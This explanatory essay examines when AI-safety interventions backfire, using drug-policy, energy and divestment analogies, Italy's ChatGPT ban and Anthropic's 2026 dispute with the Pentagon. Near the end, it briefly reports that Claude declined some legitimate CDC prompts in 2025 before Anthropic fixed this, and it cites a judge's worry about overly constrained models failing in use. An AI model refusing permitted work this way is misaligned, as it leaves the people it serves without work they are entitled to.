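# When safety interventions at AI labs backfire and leave outcomes worse

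## What it means for a safety intervention to backfire

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its board had removed its chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2023). He was chief executive again by 22 November, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*. Boards, employees, customers and governments sometimes take steps this drastic to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, and a recurring worry in AI governance is that some of these steps leave it less safe than if nobody had acted. An intervention is a deliberate act intended to make the development or use of AI safer. The intervener is the party that takes this action, and the target is the party whose behaviour the intervener wants to change.

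The target of a safety intervention is usually a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million.

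Different parties hold different levers over these companies:

- A board can dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023 the board of a non-profit governed the whole company, and its independent directors held no shares.
- Lab leaders decide what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to. Their hold is weaker than it looks. According to *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an Altman who tried to close OpenAI would meet resistance from the company and from Microsoft, and might well lose his job.
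- Employees can resign, report hazards to the authorities or go public. In July 2026, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts, 1,293 employees of frontier companies signed a call for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.
- Customers can stop buying or switch to a competitor.
- Campaigners have little direct hold on a lab and work through everyone else, with publicity, lawsuits, lobbying and boycotts.
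- Governments can pass laws, ban products, withhold contracts and restrict exports. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July.

The June order was an export-control measure. Perez points out that Congress has given no agency a general power to halt an AI system. An executive order signed a week earlier also stated explicitly that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. A government that wants to stop a system quickly therefore has to use a power meant for another purpose, and in this case doing so cut off a great many people whom the order did not name.

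### Backfire and the baseline

An intervention backfires when it leaves the measure it was meant to improve worse than the baseline, which is what would have happened without the intervention. People can easily confuse this baseline with conditions before the intervention, a serious mistake in a field that changes as fast as AI. If harmful incidents double in the year after a new rule, for example, the rule has backfired only if there would have been fewer incidents without it.

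Energy economists have defined backfire most carefully, because better insulation and boilers encourage people to use more heat. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (Britto, Oliveira and Kleinebrahm, 2026) models a household that can pay for a retrofit, and compares it at each moment with the same household without the retrofit. If the household wants an amount of heat *s* and its heating has efficiency *η*, it burns *s/η* of fuel. Backfire occurs when the household burns more fuel than it would have without the retrofit. If the retrofit raises efficiency from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, backfire requires the household to want over 40% more heat than it otherwise would. A smaller increase is called "rebound", and the household still saves fuel, though less than if it had wanted no extra heat.

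The same threshold can be expressed as a percentage. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines rebound as the share of the expected energy saving that fails to appear, so 100% means no saving and anything higher is backfire. One estimate it cites, for the Spanish economy, is 87%. That result is disappointing, but it isn't backfire, because 13% of the expected saving remains. The same would be true of a restriction on one AI lab if equally careful rivals picked up 87% of the restricted work.

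The clearest way to establish what would have happened without an intervention is to use a control group. In *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 57 schools in Perth, Australia, to either a programme built around infant simulators or ordinary health education, and followed the girls until they turned 20. In the programme schools, 8% of 1,267 girls had given birth, compared with 4% of 1,567 in the control schools, and the risk of pregnancy was 36% higher after adjustment. This is an unusually clear case of backfire because pregnancy was more common in the group given the programme meant to prevent it.

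Researchers cannot randomly choose which frontier labs dismiss their chief executives. For AI, they have to argue for a baseline using what the target had planned, what its rivals were doing and what happened in comparable cases, and a verdict of backfire is only as good as that argument. A shortage of documented backfires is also weak evidence that they are rare if researchers do not look for them. Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, report that only one of 35 quantitative studies on teaching people to think critically about health choices checked for a possible adverse effect.

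### What does not count as backfire

A rule that every lab ignores has failed but not backfired, because outcomes are the same as they would have been without it. A rule that halves the number of accidents but makes AI too expensive for hospitals to use has worked, though the tradeoff may not have been worth it.

Backfire is harder to distinguish from harm on some other measure. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli, 2023) borrows two terms from earlier work on public health. "Paradoxical effects" worsen the outcome that the intervention targeted, as when participants in an education programme in England had more pregnancies than the comparison group. "Harmful externalities" worsen other outcomes, as when a drug relieves pain but causes addiction. Only paradoxical effects count as backfire in the sense defined above.

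Bavli also uses a stricter comparison. He calls a decision a public health error if its results were substantially worse than those of an available alternative, so even a measure that did some good can be an error. An intervention backfires only if its results are worse than those of doing nothing. Neither term implies negligence, since a careful decision based on the best evidence can still turn out badly. Harm to the intervener is not backfire in itself either. Bavli gives the example of a politician who loses an election over a policy that improved public health. The same applies to a safety researcher who loses a job over a warning that worked.

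The "backfire effect" in psychology is a different phenomenon, in which someone reads a correction of a false claim and ends up believing the claim more firmly. In the best-known experiment, which *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showed people mock news articles in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added an official finding that it had none, and conservatives who read that correction agreed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not read it. The effect has replicated poorly. *Processing political misinformation* notes that Nyhan and Reifler found it in 2005 but not in 2006, and reports two further experiments that found no sign of it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to reproduce a similar result on vaccine myths. These findings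 are little evidence either way about whether policies backfire, since a ban can drive an activity abroad without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Entrenchment, and why interventions go wrong

Entrenchment is a form of backfire in which the person, firm or practice that the intervener opposed ends up stronger or harder to dislodge. For example, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive after his dismissal, to a board without most of the directors who had dismissed him. He is presumably harder to dismiss a second time.

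Court rulings provide larger examples. Klarman (1994), in *How Brown Changed Race Relations*, argues that the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision against racially segregated schools, *Brown v. Board of Education*, ruined southern moderates politically and brought die-hard segregationists into office. Klarman gives the death penalty as another example in a later essay. Before the Court struck it down in *Furman v. Georgia* in 1972, Americans favoured it by about 50% to 40%. The gap grew to 25 points within a few months and to 35 within another year. Rising crime may account for part of the shift, but such a fast change is hard to explain without the ruling.

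Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* explains why well-meaning people produce results like these, and the sociologist's explanation still covers most cases. One cause is ignorance, because nobody can foresee everything and the person acting may not have time to find out more. Another is error, most often the assumption that what worked last time will work again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the first result so badly that one does not stop to consider the later ones. He added two more causes, basic values that forbid weighing consequences at all and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Any of the first three might explain why a board dismisses an executive without asking what the staff will do, and the remedy depends on the cause, since more research cures ignorance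 but does not help a board that does not want to know.

Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results must be bad. Bad results can also be foreseen, since people may clearly see that an intervention could backfire and go ahead anyway.

### Adding up the effects

Whether an intervention has backfired depends on a sum with four terms:

*net effect = harm prevented directly − harm displaced − harm added by the reaction − influence lost for later*

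Displaced harm comes from any restrained activity that reappears elsewhere. The reaction covers what people do because they resent or fear the intervention. Lost influence is the harm that the intervener could have prevented later with a position or reputation it no longer has. Each term has to be measured in the same unit, over the same period and relative to the baseline. The intervention backfires if the total is negative. Any of the three deductions can be a gain instead; for example, reactions sometimes help.

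In an invented case, a lab is about to release an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, with weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The outcome is measured by the number of serious attacks over the next two years, which would be 100 without any intervention. On the morning of the launch, the lab's safety committee vetoes the release without giving a reason, which prevents 60 attacks. But many customers still want an agent and go to a rival with a similar product and fewer checks, which leads to 35 attacks. Inside the lab, engineers who have lost a year's work side with the chief executive, who cuts testing on other products to catch up, and this leads to 20 more attacks. The chief executive also abolishes the committee's veto, which it would have used the following year to prevent another 15. Although the veto did most of what the committee wanted, the net number of attacks prevented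 is 60 − 35 − 20 − 15 = −10, so there are 110 attacks instead of 100.

With displacement alone, the committee would still have achieved a net reduction of 25 attacks. The reaction and the loss of its veto turned that gain into a loss, and both resulted partly from how the committee acted. If it had given notice and an explanation, the reaction might have added 5 attacks and the committee might have kept its veto, for a net reduction of 20.

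The result in this example also depends on a figure that no one can forecast closely. If the rival's product had led to 20 attacks instead of 35, even the abrupt veto would have come out 5 ahead. For this reason, *Quotes*, a collection of recent passages on backfire in AI safety, expresses doubt that anyone can say whether a given intervention is good or bad on balance without an arbitrary judgment. In an October 2025 interview it quotes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that even research on keeping AI systems honest could do great harm by drawing people away from a better approach or persuading them that they have solved the problem. The doubt is fair when an intervention's good and bad effects nearly cancel out, but it has less force when one effect is much larger than the others, as in some documented cases.

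### The choice of measure and of time horizon

Whether a safety intervention has backfired depends on its aim, because a policy can improve one part of safety while damaging another. In a November 2025 interview in the same collection, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, describes a common view among people who fear catastrophe from AI that fewer labs would be better, because a handful can coordinate and a regulator can watch them. She worries that if this works, it will leave an extremely powerful technology in very few hands. Suppose a licensing law cuts ten labs to two, lowering the risk of losing control of AI but concentrating power. The law has backfired if its sponsors wanted to keep power dispersed. If they wanted to reduce the risk of losing control, it achieved its aim but caused harm on another measure. It is fairest to judge interveners by the aim they stated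 before they acted and to record the other effects separately.

Whether an intervention seems to have backfired can also depend on when it is judged, and *Brown* is the best-documented case. By Klarman's figures, about 0.16% of black children across the South attended school with whites in 1959–60, five years after the ruling, and 1.2% did in 1963–64. Meanwhile, segregationists were winning elections. An observer in 1960 could reasonably have concluded that the decision had barely integrated schools and had backfired politically. By 1972–73, the share attending school with whites was 91.3%. Klarman argues that the backlash helped cause this increase. In his account, the politicians it put in power met peaceful demonstrators with police dogs and fire hoses, and television showed the violence to northern whites who had been indifferent. These viewers then demanded the civil rights laws that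 finally gave desegregation some force.

That does not mean *Brown* caused all of the 91.3%. The big rise came only after Congress threatened to cut off federal money from segregated schools, and we can only guess what would have happened in the South without the ruling. Crediting an intervention with a good outcome long afterwards requires a causal argument, just as blaming it for a bad outcome the next morning does.

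The same reversal could happen at an AI lab. A week after an intervention, a staff revolt and a rival's new customers may make it look like a backfire. Two years later, a testing law that grew out of the quarrel may have prevented more harm than the quarrel caused. An early benefit can also reverse. In the model by Britto and colleagues, a household heats more as it grows richer, so a retrofit that saves fuel at first becomes more likely to backfire over time. They judge the overall effect by adding up the difference in fuel use over all future dates, weighting each date by the damage that fuel does then and discounting the distant ones. Later effects can outweigh an early loss or gain in such a total.

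Three conditions are supposed to predict an intervention's net effect. An exit option is another supplier, employer, country or product that the target or its partners can turn to, and it determines how much displacement occurs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that if OpenAI closed, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek would carry on in its place. A coalition reaction occurs when employees, investors, users, firms or voters rally to defend the target, as the engineers who sided with the chief executive did in the invented case. Irreversibility is the degree to which an action's effects persist after the intervener withdraws it, and it determines how long a mistake does harm.

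## Exit options: when the restrained activity moves elsewhere

When a lab refuses a customer, the effect on safety depends on where the customer goes next. The customer might buy from another lab or download a free model and run it themselves. Engineers can take the same work to a new employer, and users can reach a chatbot banned in their country through a server abroad. People who boycotted ChatGPT in 2026 could switch to other chatbots. If a lab pauses alone, its rivals keep training, and Chinese firms that lose access to American chips can look for other chips. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, drug-policy experts see this kind of displacement so often that they call it the "balloon" effect, because pressure in one place makes the problem bulge in another.

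Someone less careful may well step in when an activity is restricted, as opponents of restrictions often say, but that alone doesn't make the restriction backfire.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an intervention stops *N* units of an activity, each of which would have done harm *h*. A share *s* of those units reappears elsewhere, and each of them does harm *k*. The intervention removes *N × h* of harm and adds *N × s × k*, so that

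*change in harm = N × (s × k − h)*

Displacement makes the intervention backfire only if the share of the activity that reappears, multiplied by its new harm per unit, is greater than the original harm per unit. For example, if an intervention stops 100 units with a harm of 1 each, and 60 of them reappear with a harm of 2 each, total harm rises from 100 to 120. If the 60 units reappear with a harm of 1.5 each, total harm falls to 90, even though most of the activity has survived and become more dangerous.

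The smaller the share of the activity that reappears elsewhere, the more harmful the substitute must be for the intervention to backfire. The substitute must be more than twice as harmful as the original if half the activity comes back, and more than four times as harmful if a quarter does.

Displacement alone can make an intervention backfire only if the substitute is more harmful than the original. Otherwise, it can only weaken the intervention. "If we don't sell it, someone else will" is therefore an argument that refusing is pointless. Showing that refusing makes outcomes worse also requires showing that the other seller is more harmful, by enough to outweigh the harm avoided when some customers give up.

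This reasoning assumes that the intervention stops at least as much activity as reappears elsewhere. But a restriction can also help create a new market that outgrows the old one. In that case *s* exceeds 1, and the intervention backfires even if the substitute is only as harmful as the original. The share must also exclude customers who would have switched to a rival without the intervention, however bad the rival is.

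### OxyContin and heroin

Economists have measured displacement to a worse substitute most closely in American drug policy. In 1996 Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a painkiller pill that releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Anyone who crushed the original pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that turns gummy when crushed. The company gave no public notice of the switch, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018).

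The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin, as intended, with self-reported misuse falling by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin is a similar drug that is often cheaper, and buyers cannot know how strong it is. Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after barely changing for a decade.

The timing is suggestive, but states were also closing clinics that handed out opioids freely and setting up databases to track prescriptions. To separate these causes, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states with each other. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, and a new pill should matter most where misuse was most common. Their basic equation was

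*deaths (state, year) = state effect + year effect + δ (year) × earlier misuse rate (state)*

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for changes that affected the whole country, such as a fall in the price of heroin. The coefficient *δ* is the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of earlier misuse. It stayed near zero until 2010 and then climbed. When the equation also allows for differences in population and policy, each point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013 and a 0.8-point fall in misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.1 deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse removed, or roughly three extra heroin deaths a year for every thousand fewer people misusing the pill. On these estimates, the new pill accounts for as much as 80% of the rise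 in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

Those deaths are only the displaced harm. The new pill presumably also prevented some deaths from OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues found no net change in overdose deaths from all drugs by 2013, though the data were too noisy to exclude a modest effect in either direction. In the break-even condition, *s × k* was about equal to *h*, so the new pill had not clearly backfired.

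Evans and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from monthly data, in which heroin deaths start to climb in September 2010, one month after the switch. They also tested directly whether the exit option mattered, by dividing the states into four groups according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the switch. They took a high rate of heroin deaths as a sign that heroin was easy to buy. Up to the end of 2012, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the switch in three of the groups. In the fourth, where both drugs had been easy to get, combined deaths grew slightly faster if anything. The switch may therefore have saved lives where heroin was scarce but not where it was plentiful. This is good evidence that exit options matter, although the benefit in the other three groups looks less certain once data for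 2013 and 2014 are included.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. They estimate that the new pill came to raise the overall overdose death rate, by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, when it more than doubled the rate they would otherwise have expected. Heroin had become deadlier because dealers supplying a larger market had begun to mix in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong. Illicit opioid use also seems to have spread beyond the people who had given up OxyContin. Cocaine deaths that also involved synthetic opioids rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest, but other cocaine deaths did not. First-time admissions for heroin treatment also rose faster in those states, although many people had hoped that a pill that was harder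 to abuse would reduce new addictions.

The figure of 11.6 is less certain than the rest because Powell and Pacula had to estimate what would have happened in a country where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no state comes close to that. Their comparison between real states is more reliable. In 2017, a state whose misuse rate before the switch was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 as a result.

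Some researchers doubt that the new pill was to blame. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a study based on interviews, describes the evidence as limited and mixed, and cites research that dates the move to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but a slow rise does not explain the sharp break in the trend in 2010, or why the break was largest where people had misused OxyContin most. Florida's crackdown on its pain clinics is a better rival explanation, since people drove there from many states to buy pills. Evans and colleagues calculate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in the states that used those clinics, and most of the crackdown came a year too late to have started the rise. It is harder to say how much the new pill contributed to the later fentanyl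 crisis, because fentanyl might have spread even if the heroin market had been smaller.

The new pill can also be judged by its effect on misuse, not just on overdose deaths. Evans and colleagues think that the total number of people misusing opioids or heroin probably fell, since people who misused painkillers outnumbered heroin users by about ten to one. The pill therefore succeeded if Purdue's aim was to reduce misuse, though it did terrible harm, and it backfired if the aim was to save lives.

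Alpert and colleagues recommend treating addiction to reduce demand for every drug at once, or restricting the substitutes along with the original drug. The AI equivalent of restricting substitutes would be a rule that binds every lab selling a similar model, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

### Germany's nuclear power stations

Almost all of an activity is likely to reappear elsewhere when people cannot easily do without it. Households, for example, use about as much electricity whether it comes from uranium or coal. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline within days. By May the government had decided to close those eight for good and the rest by 2022.

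Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels shortened people's lives. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes explains how they built the baseline. They used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared its predictions with and without the reactor closures. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

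A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this harm. German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the country's renewable capacity rose from 52 to 112 gigawatts, according to the working-paper version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020). If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal, so the harm came from coal plants that would otherwise have run less. This argument would be weaker if the closures had caused the boom in renewables, but Deschenes reports that the result holds after allowing for the extra investment.

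The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. The working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), attributed over 70% of that to 1,100 excess deaths a year. The published estimate is considerably lower. The closures also reduced the risk of accidents and the amount of nuclear waste, but these benefits are hard to price because a serious accident is very rare and very expensive. Jarvis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

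Whether the closures backfired depends on their purpose. If the government wanted fewer nuclear accidents, they succeeded, despite the deaths from coal smoke. They backfired if it wanted to protect Germans from the dangers of power generation as a whole. The same ambiguity arises when a lab refuses to release a risky product. The refusal almost certainly reduces accidents from the lab's own product, but it reduces accidents overall only if the products that customers use instead are safe enough.

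The German public still supported the phase-out, with 81% in favor in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that visibility is one reason. Everyone would know about a nuclear accident, and many Germans remember Chernobyl, but nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Displaced harm often falls on people the intervener never meets, through a supplier nobody associates with the original decision, so an intervention can backfire without the people responsible ever finding out.

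### Investors who leave

Investors, customers and employees can also try to change a company by leaving it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted this kind of exit with "voice", which means staying and pressing for change. He worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves an organisation without its best critics. Safety researchers who resign from a lab in protest and investors who sell its shares both take this risk.

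*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model of polluting companies. Each company can pay a fixed sum to become clean. Some investors are "socially responsible", which means they give other people's welfare a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the weight they give their own.

Voice works surprisingly well in this model. As an invented example, suppose cleaning up would cost a company 60 and prevent damage of 100. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose 0.00006 if it cleaned up. Even if her *λ* is only 0.01, she values the net benefit to society of 40 at 0.4, so she votes to clean up. A majority of slightly altruistic shareholders is therefore enough to produce the best outcome for society.

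Exit works less well than voice (shareholder voting) because selfish investors partly undo its effect. When responsible investors sell their shares, the price falls, which gives managers a reason to clean up, but selfish investors then buy the cheaper shares. Selling also costs the responsible investor something. If even the most responsible investors are unwilling to bear most of the clean-up cost, nobody sells and no company changes. Exit does better than voice only if most investors are purely selfish, because a selfish majority would vote down any clean-up.

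Broccardo and colleagues also show that, in their model, exit can reduce social welfare by pushing companies to clean up even when that costs more than the damage it prevents. This is not a backfire, because pollution still falls, which is what the investors wanted.

The case for voice also depends on investors having a binding vote, which they may not have in a frontier lab, as at OpenAI under its non-profit board. Without one, they have to rely on persuasion, and leaving may be more effective.

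Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that divestment can increase pollution. They measured how companies' greenhouse-gas emissions per dollar of revenue changed when raising money became more or less expensive. The dirtiest fifth of companies became considerably dirtier when capital cost more, while cheaper capital did little to improve the cleanest fifth, which had hardly any emissions left to cut. On average, a dirty company emitted 261 times as much as a clean one per dollar of revenue, so even a small deterioration among the dirty companies outweighs any improvement the clean ones can make. Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that a company short of money keeps its old equipment running for quick returns and puts off investments that would make it cleaner. The target itself becomes more harmful in this account, without any activity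 moving elsewhere. A frontier lab short of money might similarly cut safety testing first, since testing brings in no revenue.

There are good replies to this argument:

- Divestment may be too weak to do much harm. A review that Broccardo and colleagues cite found that it has little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares. If selling a company's shares hardly changes its cost of capital, it will not make the company much dirtier, though it will not make it much cleaner either. The same review found larger effects for other kinds of investment, which matters for labs that raise their money privately.
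- A company in financial trouble differs from one that investors avoid because it pollutes. The avoided company can win investors back by cleaning up. Hartzmark and Shue answer that this incentive is very weak in practice, because sustainable funds tend to reward percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit very little.
- Emissions per dollar of revenue can rise while a company shrinks, so a dirtier company may still emit less in total.

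Hartzmark and Shue's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against withholding money from a polluter indefinitely than against threatening to sell unless the company makes a specific change. A company can respond to a conditional threat by making the change, if it believes the investors will come back.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, attached terms of this kind to its ban on ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI told users too little about the data it collected, had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data, and did nothing to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

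People in Italy could get round the ban on ChatGPT with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or switch to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and remained available. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Google searches for tools to get round internet blocks rose sharply, as did traffic on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They interpret this to mean that programmers soon found ways round the ban and lost some working time doing so.

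The halving of output is less certain than it sounds. Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated the analysis with daily data on more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence of circumvention does not depend on these results, but it is a weak guide to how many ordinary users got round the block, because programmers are better at doing so than most people.

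Lost output is a separate harm, since the Garante was trying to protect personal data. Someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI much the same data as before, and perhaps some to the VPN company too, so *k* is about equal to *h* or slightly higher. Some users must have waited for ChatGPT to return, so *s* was below 1. With those values, circumvention weakened the ban but is very unlikely to have made it backfire.

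The ban also led OpenAI to make changes that the break-even condition leaves out. In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the ban, and OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. OpenAI explained more fully which personal data it used for training. It gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data, and offered to delete false information about them when it could not correct it. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

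These concessions had limits, since a teenager can lie about their age and an objection does not remove what a model has already learned. OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway, as other European regulators were starting to ask similar questions. Still, the four-week ban, though partly evaded, produced changes that outlasted it and applied well beyond Italy, so it probably did more good than harm by the Garante's own measure.

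The Garante could obtain these changes even though ChatGPT's users had alternatives, because OpenAI itself had only poor ones. Leaving the Italian market would have meant giving up customers and risking similar bans elsewhere in Europe, whereas the Garante's conditions were easy to meet.

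## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and the ChatGPT boycott

When Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's terms in February 2026, the department had much better alternatives than OpenAI had in Italy. Other labs were willing to sell to it, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours. The government punished Anthropic for the refusal, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Anthropic, the government and the campaigners each intervened with a different aim, and any one of these interventions could have backfired without the others doing so.

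### From the demand to the courts

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

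Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

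Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

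Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI's deal followed hours later, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI amended it within days, after criticism from users and its own staff.

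In the 2010 law that Hegseth cited, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also designated Anthropic under a second law, so the company had to sue in two courts, which have disagreed:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers.
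- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning, which set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war.
- On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it in public.
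- On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).
- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it by two votes to one.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

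Lin's judgment remains in force, so other agencies and contractors may deal with Anthropic again, but the second law still lets the Pentagon exclude the company from military contracts. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The courts also disagreed about safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. This rules out remote sabotage, but a model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version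 of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the Pentagon tested its own version, which had fewer restrictions, before using it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

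### Whether the refusal left military AI less restricted

To judge whether Anthropic's refusal made things worse, we should compare the terms OpenAI obtained with the terms Anthropic refused, which would have let the Pentagon use Claude for anything lawful. If OpenAI's terms are looser than the ones Anthropic wanted, that alone doesn't show that the refusal backfired. OpenAI published parts of its contract, which allow a rough comparison.

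| | If Anthropic had accepted | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI obtained, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Any lawful use | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | Any lawful use | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct such weapons by itself where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
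| The lab's control after delivery | None | None | OpenAI supplies the model through the cloud and runs its own safeguards |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is fairly close to Anthropic's. Its weak point is the word "intentional", because Amodei had warned the Pentagon that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons clause is much looser than Anthropic's. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

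OpenAI's technical safeguards might make up for some of this. Anthropic had only written limits, since it could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor block a forbidden use. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff. After the message leaked, he apologised for it in a statement published by Anthropic. Outsiders cannot judge how well the safeguards work because they cannot observe them on a classified network.

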